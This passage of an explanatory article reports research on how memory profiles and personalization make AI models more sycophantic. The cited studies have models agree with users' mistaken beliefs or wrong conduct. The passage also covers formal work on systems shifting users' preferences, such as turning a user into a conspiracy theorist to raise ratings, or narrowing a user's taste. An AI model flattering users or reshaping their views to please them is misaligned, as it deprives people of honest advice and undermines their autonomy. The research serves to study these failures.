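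The researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote these as requests for advice that any student might make, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversation history, or with the profile. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

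| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information | Change with full conversation history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

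For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the full history did not. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Three models also became 5 to 15 points more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations that contained no personal details, so some of the increase comes from having any long text before the question.

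A second test looked at whether models explained political topics from the user's point of view. Students compared explanations written with and without their conversation history and rated how closely each reflected their own views. The history made no significant difference on average, but it significantly raised the rating, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model could work out the student's politics. The agreeable personal advice, by contrast, did not depend on how well the model understood the student's personality.

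The effect on advice could be worse if a profile contains a view about the question the user is asking. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested this with invented conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. A memory system extracted short notes from these conversations and supplied them to a model answering a related question. The study counted how often the model gave up a correct answer for the user's mistaken one.

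On moral questions, GPT-5.2 was sycophantic 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation. When it had notes from three commercial memory systems instead, the rate rose to between 18% and 41%. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The notes often recorded what the user believed but left out the assistant's correction. If the user had accepted the correction during the conversation, sycophancy fell sharply, in one system from 42% to 7%.

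Much of the problem seems to lie in how systems write profiles. When Bensal and colleagues replaced one system's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%, and the model recalled facts at least as well as before. They warn that their summaries cannot resolve contradictions that build up over many conversations.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *PersistBench*, a median failure rate for sycophancy of 97% across 18 models. But they searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, so this is not an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. They also found a median failure rate of 53% for using memories in unrelated conversations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also tests what happens when a model retrieves a stored belief, preference or decision during a new task.

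An AI system should write short answers for a user who prefers them, but it should not agree with a user's belief about a medicine just because the user holds it. A profile that stores both the preference and the belief as facts about the user makes them easy to confuse. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their profile, indicating which details influenced an answer, and letting them reduce personalization, much as Midjourney's stylize setting does for images.

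The study did not measure whether agreeable answers changed the students' views. If such answers do change views, a user may repeat a view with more confidence, and the system may store it as further evidence of what the user thinks.

### Earlier or later preferences

If a system can change what a person wants, it is unclear which of the person's preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A standard model of a decision problem gives each outcome one value. Theirs lets the value depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change:

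total value = sum over time of r(what the system does, the state of mind that judges it)

Here r is the rating the person would give in that state of mind. The formula can't be evaluated until someone decides which state of mind the rating should come from.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at 100 once he believes them. If the system does this three times and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would originally have objected to all three showings.

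The mathematics alone can't show whether this influence is wrong, because the same numbers could also describe a good teacher and a reluctant student. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to judge which influence is legitimate.

### A profile that shows only what the user likes

An image profile raises the same question in a milder form. Suppose a user slightly prefers muted images to vivid ones. A system using the profile can show only muted images, or the equal mix of both that the user would see without a profile. A month of only muted images narrows the user's taste, while a month of the mix teaches them to enjoy vivid images too. Their taste changes only during that first month. The table gives invented ratings out of ten for a month of images.

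| User's taste | Only muted images | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 6 |
| Narrowed by a month of muted images | 9 | 5.5 |
| Broadened by a month of both | 7 | 7.5 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preference should count. This table applies each one to the profile's choices over two months:

| Which taste counts | What the profile shows | Main problem |
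|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at each moment | Muted images in both months | It gains from narrowing the user's taste |
| The user's final taste | Muted images in both months | It ignores any earlier objection |
| The user's original taste | Muted images in both months | It leaves no room for a change of mind |
| The user's current taste, without planning ahead | Muted images in both months | It ignores the effect on later taste |
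| The taste the user would have had without the profile | Muted images, then a mixture | By then, the real user dislikes the mixture |
| The taste at each moment, but the profile must not influence it | The mixture in both months | The profile makes no difference |
| One taste that the designer considers best | Depends on the taste chosen | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every possible taste, none of which may be worse off than without the profile | The mixture in both months | The profile makes no difference |

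Four of the eight answers lead to a profile that shows only muted images. When scored by the user's taste at each moment, this profile totals 7 + 9 = 16, compared with 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 for showing the mixture throughout. Its total is higher partly because it has made the user easier to please.

Judging by the user's final taste makes this worse. The narrowed user rates each month of muted images at 9, for a total of 18, while the broadened user's ratings for two months of the mixture total 15. How the user felt about the images at the start has no effect on the result.

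Using the original taste removes any benefit from changing it, but the user's taste still narrows as a side effect. The original user also prefers muted images, so the profile shows only those. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem reward lock-in. Asking the user to rate images again may not help, because a user whose taste has narrowed will sincerely ask for more muted images.

Acting on the original preference can also lead to a result the person dislikes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him even after he wanted to stop.

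Judging images by the taste the user would have had without the profile allows for natural change. In the example, this standard selects muted images in the first month and a mixture in the second, for a total rating of 7 + 7.5 = 14.5. But a month of muted images has already narrowed the real user's taste, so they would rate the mixture at only 5.5.

The two most cautious answers avoid narrowing only by making the profile useless. Under the last one, the profile can't show muted images even for one month, because the broadened user would be slightly worse off. This rule still allows influence that every version of the user would welcome, such as showing a new style they would all enjoy, but it allows less influence when their tastes differ more.

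### What choices can't show

Pairwise comparisons raise a further objection to using the taste at each moment or the final taste. Both require comparing the narrowed user's 9 with the broadened user's 7.5, but pairwise choices reveal only the gaps between one user's utilities, so they can't show whether the narrowed user is happier. Ratings provide numbers to compare, but people may start to use the scale differently as their taste changes.

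Planning further ahead sometimes helps. Suppose the broadened user loved both styles and rated muted images at 9 and the mixture at 9.5. Showing only muted images would still total more over two months, at 16 against 15.5, but the plans would tie after three months and the mixture would be ahead from the fourth. With the original ratings, muted images stay ahead however far the system plans. Carroll and colleagues also conclude that planning further ahead helps only sometimes, because it can reveal the costs of influence but also gives a system more time to influence people.

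A profile can become too narrow even if the user's taste never changes. In the earlier example with two tastes, 12% of users who prefer vivid images would pick a muted one in the first comparison. If the generator then showed only muted images, later answers could not correct the mistake, because a choice between two muted images gives no evidence about vivid ones. Narrowing the options this way pulls the profile towards the user's own earlier answers, whereas ratings made by tired users may pull it towards popular taste.

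The choices alone don't reveal whether a user's taste has narrowed or the user has no way to express a wider one. To distinguish the two, the system has to keep showing some images that the profile would reject. Midjourney's apparently random pairs, which Gwern found wasteful, have the advantage of continuing to include such images.

A system could ask users directly how much variety they want. Someone designing a set of matching icons may want no surprises, while someone browsing for ideas may want many. The answer would not settle which taste should count, because a profile may already have influenced how much variety the user wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, in discussing efforts to protect users' autonomy or wellbeing, that what people want in the moment can differ from what they say they want after time to reflect. A profile built from quick choices between images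 records only what they want in the moment.
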